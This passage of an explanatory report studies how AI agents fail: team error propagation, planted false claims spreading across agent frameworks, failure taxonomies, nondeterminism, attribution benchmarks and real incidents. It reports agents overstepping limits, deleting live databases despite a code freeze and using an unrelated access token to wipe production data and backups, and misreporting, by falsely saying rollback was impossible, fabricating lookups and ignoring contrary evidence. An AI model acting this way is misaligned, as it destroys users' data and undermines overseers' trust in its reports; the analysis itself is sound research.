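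Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and agents have become much better at staying on task. METR's time horizons could not have grown as they have if the newest models routinely lost track of what they were doing, as agents did in early 2025. But METR's tasks have clear instructions and a defined end, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that has to run a business for months.

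## Do teams of agents multiply errors or catch them?

Developers often divide a long task among several agents. One agent's mistake can mislead others that rely on its work, but another agent may also notice a mistake the first one missed. Which happens more often depends on how the agents share information and whether they can check what they receive.

### Four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with three working agents:

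- Independent agents attempt the task without any contact, and a program joins their outputs together.
- Peers read one another's work and debate it for three rounds before settling on an answer.
- An orchestrator divides the task among three other agents and combines their results, over as many as five rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents exchange some messages directly.

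The independent agents were a weak team by design. A program joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the team had no way to correct an error.

The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts.

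Kim and colleagues also tried to give every arrangement the same amount of computation, and they report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for each. Other figures in the paper suggest that the match was loose. A single agent could take at most 10 iterations, while three agents taking three iterations in each of five rounds could take 45. A team with an orchestrator had almost the same success rate as a single agent but less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. Extra computation may therefore explain some of the teams' gains, and it makes their losses more striking.

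### Gains in finance, losses in crafting

The table compares two of the teams with a single agent. The changes are relative, so the 81% gain in finance means the success rate rose from 35% to 63%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
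| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Peers did better than the orchestrator's team on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%), but lost 42% on crafting. The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%, which is a poor guide to any particular use.

Crafting suits a single agent because each step depends on the one before. In one example from the paper, a single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe and moving six pieces of diorite to the crafting grid. In a team with an orchestrator, one agent was assigned to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. Only the third was needed, because looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages. Independent agents did even worse,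 perhaps because joining three separate attempts does not produce one valid sequence of moves.

Financial analysis is easier to divide because agents can work on separate parts without waiting for one another. A single agent searched for merger news, then company filings, and ran short of steps before it had researched enough. In a team, one agent could study news and regulation while another read the filings and a third assessed the effect on operations.

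### When a second agent helps

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop paying off once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A simple calculation shows why such a ceiling could exist. Suppose a reviewer repairs 30% of wrong answers but spoils 5% of right ones. If 20% of the answers it receives are wrong, it repairs 6% of the total and spoils 4%, so the error rate falls to 18%. If only 5% are wrong, it repairs 1.5% and spoils 4.75%, and the error rate rises to 8.25%. The same reviewer helps a weak agent and harms a strong one. (The numbers are invented.)

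The evidence for a threshold at 45% is weaker than the paper suggests. The term for the ceiling in its statistical model was significant at first (p = 0.004), but not after the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The result that remained significant shows only that teams tend to do well on tasks that a single agent also does well. The threshold matched the results for about 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tests, but peers improved on a single agent at office tasks, where the single agent's success rate was already 63%.

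The researchers later tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, but only on web research. The best team beat the single agent with all three models, by 7% for GPT-5.2 and about 40% for the Gemini models. Independent agents did 22% worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but slightly better with both Gemini models, so their poor record does not hold for every model. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

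Researchers disagree about whether teams of agents are worth the extra computation. *PACE* (2026) discusses work by Tran and Kiela, who gave single agents and debating teams the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require linking several facts. Debate led by about 8 percentage points at 100 tokens, but that limit was so low that it cut off both methods' reasoning. From 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, single agents led by 2 to 4 points. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) matched running time instead and used tests of general reasoning. Debate scored 1.3% higher than choosing one model's most common answer over repeated attempts, and a method in which agents build on one another's answers scored 2.7% higher.

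*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such results. The theoretical case for a single agent assumes that the length of its input does not affect its accuracy at each step. If accuracy falls as the input grows, dividing the work can help by keeping each agent's input short, even though each handoff loses some information. The paper cites a team that completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps. Extra agents add less when they make the same mistakes, so *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates how many members of a team contribute independent evidence.

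### What the 17-fold figure measures

The best-known result from Kim and colleagues is that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for a team with an orchestrator. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, and even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

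The paper defines two kinds of amplification. Task-level amplification compares how often a team and a single agent fail:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of independent agents fails about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. In their results, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time on average and independent agents 37.0%, so their failure rates were 53.4% and 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. The ratio for the other three teams was between 0.98 and 1.03, so on average they failed about as often as a single agent.

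The 17.2 figure is trace-level amplification, the extra work caused by coordination failures. The researchers estimated it from the tokens in execution traces, the logs of what each agent wrote and did. On this measure, teams of peers scored 7.8 and hybrid teams 5.1. The two measures can differ widely because a team can waste a lot of work and still get the right answer, or fail a task that a single agent would also have failed.

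In the same paper, teams whose members checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis. Independent agents made 4.6% more than a single agent. An orchestrator was especially good at preventing agents from leaving out facts they had already established, which happened at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams and 1.8% in teams with an orchestrator alone. Catching factual errors did not raise the average success rate, so the overhead of coordination probably cancelled out the benefit.

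In the paper's statistical model, trace-level amplification did not significantly predict success once the model included other measures, such as how many extra turns a team took (p = 0.658). It may have mattered more on tasks a single agent does well, but this effect was not significant after correcting for the number of predictors tested.

The high p-value does not show that spreading errors are harmless. Kim and colleagues gave each of the five arrangements a single amplification score and used it for all six benchmarks. The score therefore has only five values, so the model can hardly separate its effect from the effects of everything else that differs between the arrangements.

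### Following an error from agent to agent

Three studies from 2026 followed errors as they passed between agents, and their results seem to conflict. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that writes reports on company accounts. A researcher extracts figures from official filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Each later agent receives only the previous agent's text, so only the researcher sees the filings.

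Singh and Pawar changed 346 of the researcher's figures before passing them on, most of them by 15% to 40%. In one example, they replaced Boeing's true costs of $63.1 billion with a false figure of $71.2 billion. The analyst calculated an increase from the false figure, the writer explained the increase, and the reviewer approved a report whose numbers were all consistent.

They then searched each agent's text for the planted errors in two ways. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing any sources, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

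| Text examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72% | 92% | 98% |
| Analyst's | 60% | 73% | 84% |
| Writer's | 53% | 65% | 76% |
| Reviewer's | 51% | 67% | 76% |

Most of the decline came at the first handoff, when the analyst turned plain figures into calculations. Some of the 24% of errors that neither method found in the final text may have disappeared, though Singh and Pawar treat them all as having survived undetected. In a later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the planted figures were present in 92% of cases after the analyst's step but only 61% in the final report, so the later agents had dropped or replaced more than a third of those that remained.

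The paper's statement that 89.3% of errors escape at the last handoff could also mislead. It comes from a version of the chain with a check after each of the first three agents. The last check flagged 10.7% of all the planted errors, but only about a quarter of the errors were left by then, so it caught roughly 43% of those it could have caught.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false claim in six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They put the claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the claim, even in teams with a reviewer or tester. The researchers call this false consensus.

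How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central agent, a false claim planted in that agent reached every other agent, while one planted in an ordinary worker reached only 10% to 16% of them. In another test, the researchers inserted a plainly worded false claim into ordinary messages, and it rarely affected the team's final output. The highest rate was 47%, for one framework on problems with strict rules. Deliberately deceptive messages, which are attacks rather than accidents, spread far more.

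Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from epidemics. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts a false claim after reading it in another agent's message, and δ the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. A claim that few agents hold tends to spread when

βρ > δ

where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If everyone reads everyone else's messages, ρ is the number of colleagues each agent has. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.25, a claim fades among three agents, because 0.1 × 2 is less than 0.25, but spreads among five, because 0.1 × 4 is more.

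In the experiments, β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 and δ never exceeded 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim once they had adopted it. The condition is only a rough guide. In a strict one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the condition never predicts growth, even though an error can still reach the last agent.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found the opposite tendency. They studied mistakes the models made by themselves, running 500 chains of two or three agents on general topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and gave it an inconsistency score from 0 to 1, based on reference facts and a language model's judgment. In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for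 the last.

At each handoff, agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the tracked claims and amplified 7.3%. In another 15.2% of cases, they deleted a claim or wrongly changed a correct one. Leaving out claims can make an answer safer, but these deletions and mistaken changes may be why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, even as inconsistency decreased.

The order of the models makes the improvement hard to interpret. The paper's average scores match exactly if GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B always went third. If so, Llama may have scored well because of how it writes rather than because it caught earlier errors. But some of the improvement seems to come from revision itself, since a single model improved from 0.418 to 0.371 when it revised its own answer.

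### Why the results differ

| | Source of the errors | What later agents could use to check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Pawar | Planted false figures | Only the previous agent's text | Errors became harder to find |
| Xie and colleagues | A planted outdated notice | Messages within the team | Every agent adopted the claim in five of six frameworks |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The models' own mistakes | The question, all earlier answers and general knowledge | Inconsistency fell, and accuracy fell slightly |

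The most likely explanation is that agents catch errors when they have an independent way to check them. A model's training includes a lot about photosynthesis, but the model can't determine from a tidy report that a company's costs were $63.1 billion and not $71.2 billion. An instruction about where data is stored is even harder to question, because agents are supposed to follow instructions.

Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Singh and Pawar's errors were specific figures stated with full confidence, while a model's own mistakes may be vague claims that another model would readily rewrite. But a model may also be more likely to accept the kind of mistake it would make itself. The three studies also measured different things: a detector's success, an agent's reliance on a claim and an answer's inconsistency score. These need not rise or fall together.

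One of Singh and Pawar's experiments comes closest to testing the explanation. They used a program to compare the figures with correct values at every handoff and pass corrections to the next agent. Only 16% of the planted errors reached the final report, compared with 61% without any checks. When the program ran only at the end, 58% remained, but this version could not correct anything, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking early. Reports checked at every handoff scored lower for internal consistency, partly because agents sometimes removed a wrong figure without replacing it with the right one.

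How well a team handles errors also depends on whether its agents question each other's instructions. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes an experiment called MAS-FIRE, in which researchers told one agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally. Teams using GPT-5 coped with this fault only 6.3% of the time, while teams using the weaker DeepSeek-V3 did so 70.6% of the time, apparently because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more faithfully. Teams that passed work along a one-way chain were also much more fragile than teams that went back over their work.

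### How teams fail without planted errors

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced the best-known classification of team failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They identified 14 kinds of failure by closely studying 150 execution traces. A language model then labelled a larger collection, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts at 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. According to Meiklejohn, the model's labels were 94% accurate measured against those of human experts, and the frameworks failed on 41% to 87% of tasks.

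| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

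An earlier version, based on just over 200 traces, gave similar shares of 42%, 37% and 21%, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Many of these failures can also occur with a single agent. The agent in the Turner run repeated a useless step dozens of times while working alone, and a single agent can also act against its own reasoning or stop too early. The two kinds that most clearly involve more than one agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, make up less than 3% of the total. MAST therefore describes what goes wrong in teams, but its percentages can't show how much of it teamwork caused. Measuring that would require running single agents on the same tasks and labelling their failures in the same way.

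The shares also count every failure equally, however serious, and depend on the researchers' choice of seven frameworks. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the teams in those frameworks shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of MAST's 14 kinds of failure, including repeated steps, assume such a shared process, so they do not apply to agents that have different owners and keep private records. Those agents can also fail in ways that MAST does not list, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability they need.

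Some failures do not fit any single category in a shared classification system such as MAST. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that estimated probabilities. In one case, agents dropped a correct minority view after their peers criticised it. In another, later agents turned thin evidence into a confident estimate without checking it. Both failures fit MAST well. In a third case, the agents moved towards a midpoint as they sought agreement, which did not cleanly match any of MAST's 14 failure types.

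Good communication is not always enough either. Meiklejohn describes Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which each agent held part of the information needed to solve a problem. The agents generally contacted the right agents and exchanged the right facts, but failed to combine those facts into a correct answer.

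## Why are these failures hard to predict and to explain afterwards?

An agent's average success rate is a poor guide to how its next run will go. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks might fail on the same fifth every time, in which case its operator can give those tasks to someone else. But if it might fail on a different fifth each time, the operator has to check its work on every task.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to measure such differences. They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent handles requests from simulated customers. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

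### Twelve measures of reliability

The researchers ran every task five times. They also ran tasks with reworded instructions, different data formats and tools that sometimes failed. They used the results to calculate twelve measures in four groups. The table explains one measure from each group and gives the range of scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online leaderboard.

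| Group | Example | How it works | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded | 0.55–0.87 |
| Robustness | Prompt robustness | Accuracy with reworded instructions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that the agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed | 0.54–0.75 |
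| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the stated rules | 0.67–0.99 |

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails therefore counts as perfectly consistent, and the least accurate agent, which was right 17% of the time, scored 0.80. These figures use the paper's corrected formula. The formula in an early version wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results.

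For an operator deciding which results to check, the most important measure is discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates correct results from incorrect ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent had 80% accuracy but a discrimination score of only 0.54, so its confidence was almost no help in finding its mistakes. The agents rated their own confidence after finishing each task, which is often the only estimate that users of a commercial model can get.

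Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but rewording an instruction often hurt performance more.

### Did reliability improve less than accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe harm. On the leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

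The two scales are hard to compare, though, because even the least reliable agent scored 0.92 for robustness, which leaves little room for improvement. A fairer comparison uses how far each agent falls short of a perfect score. The most reliable agent's shortfall is 58% smaller than the least reliable agent's on reliability, and 70% smaller on accuracy. The gap is still larger for accuracy, but by much less than the raw ranges suggest. Reliability and accuracy are also strongly correlated, at about 0.92 across the 15 agents.

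Some of that correlation is built into the overall score, which measures predictability as 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the outcome. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so a more accurate agent can score higher even if it is no better at telling when it will fail. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the top and bottom agents.

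The separate measures are more informative. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low across all models, but the four most accurate agents have the four highest consistency scores, between 0.81 and 0.87. An agent with the same 80% chance of success on every task would score about 0.49 over five runs. A score of 0.85 therefore means that success depends mostly on the task, as it did in METR's results for GPT-5.

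The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All four were more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The update also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including through copies posted online. The tracker has no results for later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unclear whether the pattern still holds.

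### Why identical requests lead to different runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's results vary when nothing about the test changes. They tested three open models in two harnesses at two randomness settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on 500 software repair tasks, for 60,000 attempts in all. The gap between the lowest and highest of the ten scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A new agent that beats an old one by two points in a single run may therefore be no better.

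The variation is larger for individual tasks. The strongest model, Devstral-2, solved an average of 63.5% of tasks per attempt. It solved 76.2% at least once in five attempts but only 49.1% all five times, so it solved about 27% of tasks in some attempts but not in others. For the weaker DeepSWE-preview, that share was 37%.

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate, because the software usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model calculates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes every run identical.

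Setting the temperature to zero removed the deliberate randomness but did not make the agent's results repeatable. Scores varied about as much as before, and DeepSWE-preview's success rate in one harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

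Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces changes in this order mainly to variation in batch size, rather than to the unpredictable timing of parallel processors, which many engineers had blamed. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The company describes how to make the calculations independent of batch size, which can make them slower.

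A rounding difference usually changes nothing, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can reverse their ranking, and the model then continues from a different token. If that token is part of an agent's command, the command may return a different result and lead to a different next step. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

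The environment can change too. A search engine may return different pages an hour later, or a tool may time out once and work the next time. Even a perfectly repeatable model would then receive a different input.

### Clustered errors and talk of chaos

Agents might be chaotic, since tiny differences can change the course of a run. Song and Cai (2027) tested this idea on puzzles, customer service, simulated households and other tasks in *World Model Science*, which appeared in September 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference. At each step, they compared the state of the task implied by the agent's log with its true state. They called an unbroken series of steps with a large error an avalanche.

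On the customer-service tasks, errors came in longer bursts than they would if each step failed independently. A two-state model like the one used earlier for recovery can explain much of this clustering. In this model, an agent that is wrong at one step tends to be wrong at the next.

The term avalanche comes from the theory of self-organised criticality, whose standard example is a sandpile. An added grain usually moves a few others but occasionally sets off a huge slide, and the sizes of the slides follow a power law, so there is no typical size. Song and Cai found that a power law with an upper limit on size fitted the agents' avalanches better than a pure power law. So did a lognormal distribution, which can arise without a critical state.

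In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially at first, so weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks. Song and Cai measured how far pairs of puzzle runs drifted apart. The gap stayed small, averaging 0.12, when steps depended on one another only at the shallowest level. With deeper dependencies, it averaged about 1.9 but stopped growing within about ten steps.

Exponential growth fitted better only in the shallow case. In the deeper cases, slower power-law growth fitted better in about two thirds of the pairs. However, the two fits differed on average by less than 0.7 on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure for comparing models, and statisticians usually treat a difference below 2 as negligible. The gap within each pair also had to stop growing eventually, because a finite puzzle can contain only a limited number of errors.

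The study is good evidence that errors cluster and persist, but weak evidence of chaos. Song and Cai use the term "weak chaos" and acknowledge that they found no sharply defined critical state. They also had little success in predicting failures early. Signs of trouble early in a customer-service run predicted later failure with an AUC of 0.616, where 0.5 is guessing, and task difficulty predicted it about as well.

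Agents often kept taking valid actions after their understanding of the task had become wrong, which helps to explain why warnings are hard to find. A monitor that checks whether each action is allowed would not flag such a run. Similarly, in the Turner run, nothing was wrong with any single message in which the agent reported that it was waiting.

### Evidence that went unused

After a failure, an investigator has the whole log and knows how the run ended. Wang and colleagues, the Villanova University team that retold the Turner run, examined 95 failed runs from six systems of cooperating agents. For each run, they recorded where the first fault that led to the failure occurred, what contradicted it and how the agents responded.

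In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. About 42% of all faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as falsely claiming to have looked something up.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the evidence reached an agent but no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs one acknowledged it and carried on. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

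Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs. A response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. Four responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent returned to the same loop in another form.

That last result can't show how often agents in general ignore evidence, because the Villanova study contains only failed runs. If an agent had noticed the evidence and fully corrected its mistake, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Most of the successful coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied did include such a recovery.

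Claude, a language model, also did all the annotation. Wang and colleagues report no check by human annotators, but they compared the origins Claude identified with existing human labels for 88 runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of them. All the runs took place in sandboxes, where agents answered questions or wrote programs, and none in the sample changed a system shared with outsiders.

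### Finding the decisive step

Reading logs is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Each run is labelled with the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step where correcting a mistake would have turned the failure into a success.

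Three experts needed 84 hours to label the runs, almost half an hour per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels. The best automated method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step where the error occurred was right only 14.2% of the time. On runs by Magentic-One, a carefully built team of agents with longer logs, the best accuracy for the step was below 9%.

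More recent figures are somewhat better. *DeFA* (October 2026) reported that a simple method, in which a model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first mistake, found the exact step in 22% to 27% of runs and came within three steps in about 60%. Being within three steps isn't very precise for many of these runs, because the 126 that did not come from Magentic-One have a median length of ten steps. In a ten-step run, always choosing the fifth step would come within three steps of seven of the ten possible answers.

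The labels used to test whether models can find the cause of a failure may be part of the problem. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Yeonjun In, Sungchul Kim and colleagues had three screened experts mark the steps that caused failure in 289 runs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts it starting with code, so they blame different steps. The researchers argue that models did poorly on earlier tests largely because those tests accepted only one answer. When they sampled several answers from a model, the answers matched the experts' different views well.

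Experts also disagree about whether a step is wrong. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people checked 1,373 steps, and their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.38 when they judged what happened to each error later.

A failure may not have a single decisive step. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. Broad labels don't identify a failure's origin either. The 44 runs that fitted MAST's "incorrect verification" category had five different kinds of origin.

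### A crash blamed on the wrong agent

Wang and colleagues also found a fault in the Who&When benchmark. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%), the model provider's content filter stopped the team by rejecting a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The benchmark scored this answer as the team's work, and the task was to identify which agent had caused the failure.

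The benchmark's labels attribute the failure to the orchestrator in four of the 25 runs and to another agent, usually the one that browsed the web, in the other 21. The harness is never labelled as the cause because the benchmark only allows agents as answers. A diagnostic tool would therefore lose marks for correctly identifying the crash and often gain them for blaming the web-browsing agent. The researchers found the crashes with a text search of all the raw logs, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's judgment.

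The browsing agent may have made a mistake earlier in some of those runs. But the label also implies that correcting the mistake would have made the run succeed, which is doubtful if the filter would have stopped the orchestrator anyway.

### What logs can establish

A complete log records what an agent wrote and what its tools returned, in order. Investigators can use it to find the step where a false statement appeared and the later steps that repeated it. But they cannot determine from the log alone whether the statement caused the failure, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

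Many logs also leave out the input each agent received. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the newer benchmark TraceElephant supplies the input behind every step, while Who&When logs keep only the outputs. Without the input, an investigator can't tell whether an agent ignored an instruction or its harness had deleted the instruction. The Claude Code bug that kept clearing old reasoning would look like forgetfulness in a log of outputs alone.

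The most direct way to test whether a step caused a failure is to correct that step and rerun the agent from there, as *AgenTracer* (2025) does. But identical runs can end differently. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time when it continues from the uncorrected step, a single success after the correction could easily be luck. If the correction raised the success rate to 60%, it would take about 100 reruns with the correction and 100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

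Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by creating the failure themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 runs that originally succeeded and then failed after someone inserted an error. Researchers know where the inserted error is, though a few of those runs might have failed on a second attempt even without it. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones agents make themselves.

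All of these methods work only if someone can run the task again. In a sandbox, researchers can restore the files and repeat the run as often as their budget allows. After a failure in a working business, the database has changed, customers have reacted and the provider may have replaced the model, so the log may be the only evidence left.

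## What harm have agent failures done in real deployments?

Outsiders rarely see the logs when an agent fails inside a business. Most public knowledge of the harm comes from posts by people who lost data, news stories based on those posts, and occasional replies from the company that made the tool. The best-known cases involve coding agents deleting files or databases.

### Replit's deleted database

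In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He described what he wanted in plain language, and the agent wrote the code. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr later published its own account of the incident.

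People at SaaStr made the first wrong assumption, which was that the app's test and live versions used separate databases. The two versions shared one, so any destructive command during development could reach real data.

The agent issued its command after some database queries returned nothing, and it later wrote that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible reason for an action without any record of what produced it. It is also unclear whether the agent's input still included the freeze instruction or a summary had left it out.

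The agent also nearly made the loss permanent by wrongly telling Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll back. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also restores the database, and Lemkin used it to recover the data. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's statement.

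Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, called this "unacceptable", and announced that the company would separate development and production databases. How much work Lemkin lost is less certain. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, he described the app as a demo containing real data and said he had lost about 100 hours of work. SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time spent before the deletion, so some of that work may have survived.

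### PocketOS and the borrowed token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

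According to a summary of Crane's report on bubbles.town, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system kept for testing, when it found that its login details did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It then searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production storage, without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so the deletion removed them too.

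Crane later reported that Railway had recovered the data. He is the source for the details of the agent's conduct, and he blames both Cursor and Railway. The agent wrote the "confession" in his title afterwards, so it deserves the same caution as the Replit agent's statements about panicking.

### The 48,218 files

A case with thinner evidence comes from Reddit, where a developer wrote in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Other reports repeat the developer's account, and Antipov (2026) notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody had independently confirmed the extent of the loss.

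According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the project was software for analysing past stock option prices. The developer reportedly told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its corrections on the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the set of copies used for testing.

The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script that would first delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 Windows directory junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. The new script treated them as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted what it found. The log listed 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were in the old mirror.

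By the time the agent told the developer, apparently accurately, that it had broken something, the script had finished. The script had also deleted files in the folder where Git, which tracks versions of code, keeps its history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer admitted having no current copy elsewhere.

### A television season that AI may not have touched

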